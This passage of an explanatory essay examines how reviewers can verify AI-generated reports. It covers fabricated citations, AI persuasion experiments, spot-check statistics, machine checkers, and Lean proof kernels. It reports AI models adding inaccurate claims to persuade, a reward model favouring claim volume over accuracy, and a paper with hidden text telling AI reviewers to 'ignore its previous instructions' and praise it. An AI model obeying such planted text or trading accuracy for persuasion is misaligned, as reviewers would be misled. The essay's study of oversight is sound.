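The journal figure leaves out rejected papers, and there may be many of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, said the checker flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Journals may be rejecting many of the worst papers while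 rarely correcting the references in the ones they accept.

Nature and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, all from five large publishers, and reporters then examined the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, and probably an undercount, because the screening software marked a few hundred more as risky that nobody checked by hand.

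In court, opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers whose brief relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such fabrications. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

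New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

Charlotin's database lists court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Each entry is an error that the filer missed and someone later noticed. Most of these filers were representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and may not have known how to look up a case. The database can't show how many fake citations no one noticed.

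Subtler citation failures may be more likely to go unnoticed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. The defendants complained that the brief contained made-up quotations and misdescribed the decisions it cited. The lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations, and the next day filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions. A reviewer can catch a made-up quotation by searching the text of the decision, but has to read and understand the decision to catch a wrong description.

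### Does a citation save the reviewer work?

Whether citations reduce the checking load depends on how often they hold up. Let *t* be the time it takes to check a claim from scratch, *c* the time it takes to check the cited source, and *p* the share of citations that support their claims. If the reviewer starts with the citation and searches from scratch only when it fails, the average time per claim is

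$$c + (1-p)\,t.$$

Citations save the reviewer time on average only when *c* is less than *pt*, where *c* is the time it takes to read the cited source, *p* is the share of citations that are right, and *t* is the time it takes to check the claim from scratch. If reading the source takes three quarters as long as checking from scratch, citations that are right less than three quarters of the time slow the reviewer down.

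If checking each cited source took one minute, citations as good as the best in the test by Onweller and colleagues (77% right) would cut the time needed to check the water report's 24 claims from 96 minutes to about 46. Citations as poor as the worst of the 11 models' (39% right) would cut it only to about 83 minutes. About 94% of the citations would have to be right for the official to finish within 30 minutes. The one-minute figure is invented, and a long or technical source would take much longer.

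The official could save more time by striking out every claim whose citation fails, without searching for other evidence. Checking the citations would then take 24 minutes, which fits in the time available. At 77% citation accuracy, the official would strike five or six claims, some of them true. This rule gives authors a reason to cite carefully and returns the work of finding evidence to them.

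Checking even a good citation shows only whether the answer matches its source. If the water company's survey was wrong, the official will accept a false claim even after a careful check. A citation to a source the official already trusts therefore saves more work than one to an unknown website.

All of this assumes that reviewers open the sources, and ordinary readers seldom do. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI-written summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and an official approving a report would presumably be more careful.

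Citations can also make readers more trusting without informing them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. The study did not measure whether citations led people to accept more false answers.

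Liu, Zhang and Liang also found that, among the four search engines they studied, those with the least accurate citations tended to get the highest ratings for usefulness. They suggest that these engines generally copied and closely paraphrased less from the pages they cited, which made their answers easier to read but less faithful to the sources. Four engines are too few to establish a rule. But if the people who rate answers during training react in the same way, a reward model would learn to reward the presence of citations more than their accuracy, unless someone pays the raters to open the links.

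## Do more claims persuade readers even when the claims are wrong?

The official has no time to check 17 of the water report's 24 claims. If adding unchecked claims makes a report more convincing, those 17 also make the official more likely to approve it. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments on political persuasion, in which people chat with a model trying to change their minds.

### More facts, more persuasion

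Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the position again. The conversations covered 707 issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people and assigned them different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

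One model then picked out the checkable claims in the conversations, and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. They checked 466,769 claims in all, and on a sample their counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Presenting facts was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Strategies that produced more claims per conversation (called "information density" in the study) also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The estimated correlation was 0.76, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The strategies differed in other ways too, so adding one claim to a given conversation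 might not add 0.30 points.

The researchers also used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the AI model, its training and its instructions:

| | Average | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.5 |
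| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

People in the most persuasive conversations read more than three times as many accurate claims as average, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

Some models became much less accurate when instructed to present more facts. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

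### What a reward model picked out

Part of the 2025 study resembles how developers train chatbots. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one to send.

With two open Llama models, using a reward model to select replies raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained only to predict changes of opinion, so it gave higher scores to replies with more claims, although no one had asked for more claims.

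At 0.30 points each, though, the extra claims probably explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The effects were also smaller in models that companies had already trained extensively. In the last experiment, selection made those models 0.8 points more persuasive and added about 0.3 claims per conversation, but the increase in claims could be due to chance.

Learning from persuasive conversations doesn't always make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models' accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and their persuasiveness didn't clearly change.

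### Do the false claims do any of the persuading?

Across all the conditions in their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. False claims may therefore just be a by-product of making more claims. They also told one Llama model to use made-up information, and persuasion did not rise. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. On political issues, a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

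False claims seem to matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. An automated check classed 91% of the theories as false.

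Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theories, and 22.8% of its claims were clearly false. In a further experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims fell to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. GPT-4o made 12 to 13 substantive claims per conversation in both experiments, so a lower claim count can't explain the drop in persuasion. However, the instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully.

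The difference between the two studies makes sense if there is plenty of true evidence on both sides of most political issues. A model limited to true claims can still argue for or against a higher minimum wage, but it soon runs short of evidence that the moon landing was faked. A report with a wrong conclusion is more like the moon landing case, because its author usually needs at least one false or misleading claim to support the conclusion. Selective use of true claims can also mislead, which may be why the truthful chatbot still raised belief in the theories a little.

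### Slowing the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of volume more directly in the 2026 study in which they coached competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Before coaching, they took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

After coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

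This limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. Short messages may be less impressive whatever they contain, and a 92-second wait gives people time to think of objections. Some other results suggest that the number of claims mattered. The limit lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood by only six or seven. In a statistical model that included both words and claims, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words.

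The debaters' own results fit this explanation less well. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them, when it should have won if claim count were all that mattered.

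The researchers also compared 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions (*R*² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The fit used the logarithm of the claim count, so an increase from 5 to 10 claims went with about the same gain in persuasiveness as an increase from 20 to 40. The gap between 89% and 75% is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because there were few conditions and a persuader who makes more claims usually also makes a larger number of accurate claims.

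### Why a longer list might convince people

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade, but can't tell from their data which are right. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a particular reader. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Judging a case by the number of arguments can be sensible when the author is human. Suppose human advocates can find 20 supporting facts for 60% of sound proposals but for only 10% of unsound ones. Seeing 20 facts should then multiply a reader's odds that the proposal is sound by

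$$\frac{P(\text{20 facts}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{20 facts}\mid\text{unsound})} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6.$$

A language model can write 20 plausible facts in support of almost any proposal. The probability of seeing 20 such facts is therefore close to 1 whether the proposal is good or bad, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1 as well. A reader who hasn't checked any of the facts should draw no conclusion about the proposal from how many there are.

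Readers could still protect themselves by noticing false claims, but people in the 2026 study mostly didn't notice them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People who read more claims felt they had learned more, whether the extra claims were accurate or inaccurate.

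Length can have a similar effect on trust in a model's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When fewer claims worked as well

Cutting claims doesn't always make a model less convincing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that people already believed. When they told it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short version and 10.9 with the long one, a difference that could be due to chance.

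At the 0.30 points per claim found for political issues, losing 8.5 claims should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points. The plausible range in this experiment was from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so that figure doesn't seem to apply here. Diminishing returns may be part of the reason, since 17.7 claims is already a lot.

The chatbot did need some facts, because belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Facts can therefore correct false beliefs as well as create them, and a model may be able to correct them with a third fewer claims for the reader to check.

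More facts don't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models with the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in 2025. The instruction raised the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17 to 20 percentage points above the control group, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not shift opinions more than others, though the researchers rated how much the models used such evidence and did not count claims.

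A high claim count no longer has to mean low accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same instruction to GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. It made about two claims per message, 2.9 times the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims counted as accurate under the same scoring rules. Still, about a quarter of the conversations with claims had at least one that did not count as accurate, though many of those claims were borderline, scoring exactly 50.

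### From persuading voters to reviewing work

Reviewers should be harder to mislead than voters because they are looking for errors, may know the subject and can open the sources. But none of these persuasion experiments gave people a piece of work to approve, varied the number of claims in it and counted the errors they missed. Someone could run that experiment with two versions of the water report, one with eight claims and one with 24, each containing the same two errors.

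Some of the objections to the persuasion results matter less for reviewers. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on the people who returned for a follow-up shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. This fading is reassuring about political opinions, but a reviewer often decides within the hour. Persuasion also doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving information about an issue was among the best ways to change people's attitudes but the worst at getting them to act, for example by signing a petition. Approving a report is also an action, but it probably depends more on what the person believes than signing a petition does.

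People are persuaded less when they are on guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to see no notice, a notice that they were talking to an AI, or a fuller notice that also explained what the chatbot wanted them to believe and quoted its instructions. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label alone, and 6.3 with the fuller notice. People who saw the fuller notice also reported arguing back more in their heads.

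But nearly all of this chatbot's claims were accurate, so the people who saw the fuller notice were mostly resisting true claims. A reviewer needs to reject false claims and accept true ones, and the experiment didn't test whether the notice helped people do that. The notice may just have made them more sceptical of everything.

People can also miss errors when their only task is to find them, as Wen and colleagues' raters did when the trained model misled them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with help from retrieved passages or a model's explanations. With such help, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate.

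Of these experiments, the one most like reviewing used questions with right and wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier trial got 47% of them right, when guessing would have got about half.

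When people didn't learn whether their answers were right, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time, and the always-right one 67%. They could not look anything up, so reviewers who can check sources might do better without being told the answers. The official with the water report won't be told the answers either, but each of the seven checks gives some evidence of whether to trust the rest of the report.

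## How far do spot checks and machine checkers stretch a reviewer's time?

How much the official can learn from seven checks is a matter of probability. Take a slightly larger case: a report with 40 claims and a reviewer who has time to check six. If four claims are false and the reviewer picks at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{\binom{36}{6}}{\binom{40}{6}} \approx 49\%.$$

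The fraction is the chance of missing all four. It divides the number of ways to choose six claims from the 36 true ones by the number of ways to choose six from all 40. More checks help, but they help much less when only one claim is false:

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of a find, four false | Chance of a find, one false |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49% | 15% |
| 12 | 78% | 30% |
| 21 | 96% | 53% |
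| 38 | 100% | 95% |

For long answers a simpler formula comes close. If a share *e* of the claims is false and the reviewer checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about

$$1-(1-e)^k.$$

If 10% of claims are false, checking six at random gives a 47% chance of finding at least one false claim, and it takes 29 checks to reach 95%. In the 40-claim report, 21 checks are enough, because each claim the reviewer finds to be true raises the share of false claims among those left.

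### Average reliability and rare errors

If a reviewer checks six of a report's 40 claims and finds no errors, that is weak evidence that the report is sound. Even if 14 of the claims were false, the reviewer would miss all 14 about 6% of the time.

Random checks are much better at measuring a model's reliability over many reports. Suppose the same model writes 50 reports of 40 claims each, and the reviewer checks six random claims in every one. That makes 300 checks. If 30 of the claims turn out false, the model's overall error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. This precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on how much the model wrote, so 300 checks would measure the error rate of two million claims almost as well as that of 2,000. (If errors cluster in a few reports, as bad citations seem to, the range is wider.)

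But a reviewer who knows the error rate still doesn't know where the errors are. Suppose each of the 50 reports contains exactly one false claim, and knowing it was false would reverse the decision. The reviewer would miss it in 85% of the reports. In 300 checks, the reviewer would find seven or eight false claims, an error rate of 2.5%, and might conclude that the model is very reliable. Some designs for AI debate also have the judge check only part of an argument, so they have to deal with the same weakness.

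### When the threat of a check is enough

Like tax audits, random checks can also change what people do before anyone checks. Suppose the reviewer rejects the whole report if any checked claim is false. An honest version of the report is worth *V* to its author if the reviewer accepts it, and adding a false claim would raise that to *V* + *g*. If *c* is the chance that the reviewer checks the false claim, adding it pays only when

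$$(1-c)(V+g) > V, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{g}{V} > \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With six checks on 40 claims, *c* is 15%, so the false claim has to add about 18% to the report's value to be worth the risk. That should deter an author from inventing a detail to look a little more thorough. But an author who expects the reviewer to reject the honest version won't be deterred, because *V* is then zero and the author has nothing to lose by being caught. When rejection is the only penalty, random checks therefore work best against padding and worst against a false claim that the conclusion depends on.

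A penalty that continues after the report can deter this author too. If an author who is caught loses *L* in future work, the false claim is no longer worth making once *L* is more than (1 − *c*)/*c* times the gain, or about 5.7 times the gain when *c*, the chance of a check, is 15%. But the penalty works only if the author can't evade it, and people whom curl banned could open new accounts.

Spot checks also deter a false claim only if the reviewer can recognise it as false. Authors who believe their own false claims have no reason to drop them, though the prospect of a check may persuade them to look again or leave out what they aren't sure of. A finished language model loses nothing when a user rejects its answer, so the penalty has to come during training.

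### Choosing which claims to check

Reviewers rarely need to pick all their claims at random. A sensible rule is to start where a minute of checking prevents the most expected harm, which is the chance that the claim is false, times the harm of accepting it if it is, divided by the minutes needed to check it. Here are some invented figures for the water report:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm if accepted and false | Minutes to check | Expected harm avoided per minute |
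|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is within the legal limit | 5% | $200,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| The oldest pipes date from 1938 | 20% | $5,000 | 4 | $250 |
| The town has 8,400 residents | 2% | $1,000 | 1 | $20 |

The official should start with the claim about lead, even though the date of the pipes is the most doubtful claim and the population is the quickest to check. An author who can predict this order can tell which false claims are unlikely to be checked, so it makes sense to use one or two of the six checks on claims picked at random.

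Claims that support other claims also deserve an early check, because an error in one can spread to the claims it supports. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that the work of checking how claims fit together grows faster than the number of claims. They don't measure this growth, but 40 claims form 780 pairs.

Reviewers usually have a fair idea of the stakes, but it is harder for them to know which claims are likely to be false. Asking the model is a bad way to find out. Mason and Anand asked four small open models how confident they were in their answers. They scored the replies by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

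The length of an answer was a better signal, with an AUC of 0.63, because made-up answers tended to be wordier. The best single signal was *token entropy*. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token. The entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% favourite against a single rival gives 0.08 bits. High entropy marked an answer as suspicious, with an AUC of 0.757.

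Mason and Anand then tested what these signals are worth to someone with a limited budget. They gave the models 200 questions. Half had known answers, and half asked about things that nobody could know or that didn't exist, such as fictional diseases, where the right response was to decline. With no checks, 75.8% of the responses were right. The researchers then used each signal to pick 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses for checking, and replaced any fabrication they found with a statement that the system couldn't answer. The first and last rows below are calculations for comparison, and assume that every check on a wrong response puts it right:

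| How the responses were chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| With perfect knowledge (calculated) | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

With the fewest checks, choosing responses by length was barely better than choosing them at random. About 59% of the checks chosen by entropy corrected a wrong response, compared with an expected 24% of random checks. With the most checks, the share for entropy fell to 48% because the additional checks went to less suspicious responses.

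Entropy failed on citations because it was low when the models invented references and higher when they gave the details of real ones. For questions about citations, the researchers therefore looked up whether the source existed, which helped at the two larger budgets.

These gains may be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half the questions invite fabrication. The test also involved choosing between whole answers, while a reviewer with one long report has to choose between claims inside it. In another test, on five other models, some of them very large, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.88. But a reviewer needs the model's token probabilities to calculate entropy, and providers of the leading models typically don't release them, whereas anyone can see how long an answer is.

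### Settling the clear cases by machine

A cheap program can also settle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a better checker. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) built such a system for a steady stream of answers. For each answer, the system picks one of several cheap checkers, favouring those that have been accurate and inexpensive so far. The checker scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the system combines that score with how many of the model's other attempts at the same question agree. It accepts the answer if the result is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the result is below a lower one, and otherwise sends it to an expensive checker.

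The system sends a small random share of the answers that the cheap checker accepted or rejected to the expensive checker as well. Without these audits, nobody would look again at the accepted answers, so a cheap checker that was too lenient would go unnoticed. If an audit finds that an accepted answer was wrong, the system raises the threshold for acceptance. Each audit result is weighted to represent the unaudited answers too, so if the chance of an audit is one in 20, the result gets 20 times the weight. The audits improve later decisions but don't reverse the decision on the audited answer.

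The user sets a target for the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, and Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the system controls this share over a long run. With a target of 5%, about five of every 100 wrong answers would get through. The guarantee applies to the stream of answers as a whole, not to any single answer. On mathematical, logical and factual questions, the system was more accurate and cheaper than an earlier method that relied on one cheap checker.

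The proof assumes that the expensive checker is always right. A human expert often won't be, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested specialists, and thresholds adjusted based on mistaken judgments would drift.

### What a machine checker costs and misses

For long reports, the cheap checker can be a language model that compares each claim with its source. The checker in *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), built around GPT-5 mini, costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims. A person would need 50 hours to check 1,000 claims at three minutes each, the pace of the annotators in the Japanese study.

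The program splits a report into claims, finds the source for each, pulls out the most relevant passages and checks whether they support the claim. Of the claims that needed a source, 62.5% had a citation of their own. For each of the others, the program looks for an earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation, which raises the share it can check to about 91%.

The low price comes mostly from two savings. Checking claims one at a time against whole documents cost $12.84 per 1,000 claims. Grouping up to 20 claims that cite the same page cut this to $3.46 and made the judgments more accurate. Reading only selected passages cut it to $0.95 but lost that gain in accuracy.

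The final version of the checker was right on 77.0% of 100 claims that people had labelled by hand. This is a poor measure of how many errors it misses, because the sources supported 82 of the claims and failed to support only five. A program that approved everything would have scored 82%. Han and colleagues therefore made a harder set by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers, and the checker scored 88.5% on it.

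Suppose, as a rough reading of the two scores, that the checker flags 88.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 23% of true ones. For the report with 40 claims, four of them false, the average result would be:

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| True claims | 27.7 | 8.3 |

If a share *e* of *n* claims are wrong, a checker that catches a share *s* of the errors leaves *ne*(1 − *s*) of them. Here that is about half an error on average, and the check costs less than four cents. A person who checks six claims at random would find 0.6 of the four errors on average and leave 3.4. Even a mediocre machine checker can therefore remove far more errors than a few spot checks.

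The report still isn't safe to accept. If misses are independent, there is a 39% chance that the checker misses at least one of the four false claims. The reviewer also has time to check only six of the roughly 12 flagged claims, and striking out the other six would remove about four true claims along with the false ones.

The real catch rate is probably lower than 88.5%, because a reversed meaning or a changed number is easier to spot than a partly supported claim, such as a figure for the whole town that comes from a survey of old houses. If the checker caught only 60% of such errors, 1.6 of the four would remain. The program also missed about 9% of the claims that people had marked in two test reports, so it would not have checked them. Like any check against a citation, it shows only whether the claim matches the source.

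Authors can also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomedical engineering paper with hidden text in one of its figures, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The text was an instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and write a "balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher has retracted the paper.

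### When checker and writer share blind spots

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 11.5% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1.3%. But if every copy of a model misses the same 10% of errors, adding copies can't get the miss rate below 10%.

The same problem arises when one model both writes and checks. Researchers chose the errors in DEER's altered set without regard to how probable the model would rate them. A model's own errors are statements it rated probable enough to write, and a copy of the model will tend to rate them probable too. The catch rate on planted errors may therefore overstate the share of a model's own errors that its copy would catch.

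*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it, with occasional help from other models. Mathematicians reviewed 21 of the system's answers to open problems, two of which correctly solved an easier problem than the one posed. The critic interprets the problem the same way as the writer, so it is unlikely to detect a misreading.

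The system also entered a contest with ten research problems, where expert referees judged six of its proofs correct, needing at most minor revisions. In one of the failures, the critic had passed a proof that relied on a technical statement the cited papers didn't establish. Schmitt and colleagues later gave that proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It rated the fault as more serious when it had a human solution to compare, and its assessment fully matched the referees' only once it had their reports.

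A copy of the same model can still help if it hasn't seen the earlier drafts. On another problem, the critic that had followed those drafts accepted the proof at seven stages, and a new critic rejected it every time. The referees also found that proof incomplete. But repeated criticism was expensive. The whole system cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems the researchers analysed, while a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four.

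Checkers become more independent when they use different evidence. Opening the source, running the code or measuring the lead again can expose an error that every model misses. Mason and Anand prove a related result for a chain of judges in which each sees only what the previous one passed on. The later judges have no more information than the first, however many there are. The result doesn't apply if a later judge goes back to the original work or looks something up.

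### What a person must still read in a machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument without judging whether it looks plausible. The need for such checks became clear on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. A referee who read 30 of the 722 manuscripts at random would have had a 12% chance of picking at least one of the three withdrawn ones.

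About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. A relatively small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. A reader therefore doesn't have to search the proof for sign errors, but still has to find out what the code proves.

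Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. By the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version in the post looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, although it has no valid proof.

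A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is too easy to prove. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. If a theorem about a complicated object contains a similar mistake, its proof can pass every check without establishing anything about the object.

The code may also prove less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

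A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with the paper quickly. The comparison takes much longer when the statement uses concepts not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. At five lines a minute, reading them would take nearly 19 hours. Xena's blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

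Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, it asked the same blogger to look at the 13 million lines of code. The blogger first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, but the check then ran out of memory. It succeeded only after Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

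The kernel can have bugs too, and AI models found several in 2026. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the project responded by adding four more kernels, and that a single command checks a proof with all of them. One, called con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software running it works correctly. A version in another programming language guards against faults in that software, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both versions, an independence that two copies of one language model don't have.

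Breitner (2026), who developed the new con-leche kernel, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people rushed to run an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis through it when the proof appeared in November 2026. Some had worried that an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had never seen one try unless asked to. The Riemann hypothesis is also an easy case for the human reader, because Mathlib already states it in a few lines.

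Few claims in the water report would benefit from such a proof. Lean could confirm that 300 homes are 12% of 2,500, but it couldn't confirm that anyone tested the water in those homes.

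## Why can a false argument be too large to refute in a debate?

Lean can check a proof of 13 million lines because every step must follow fixed rules. Most arguments, including those in the water report, don't follow such rules, so a person has to judge the steps. There may be far too many to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for a judge to settle a huge argument by reading a small part of it. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and the judge decides who wins.

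### Following one line of dispute

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks the winner. Developers would reward the winner during training, so the systems should learn to give answers they can defend. After training, a user could ask for an answer without running a debate.

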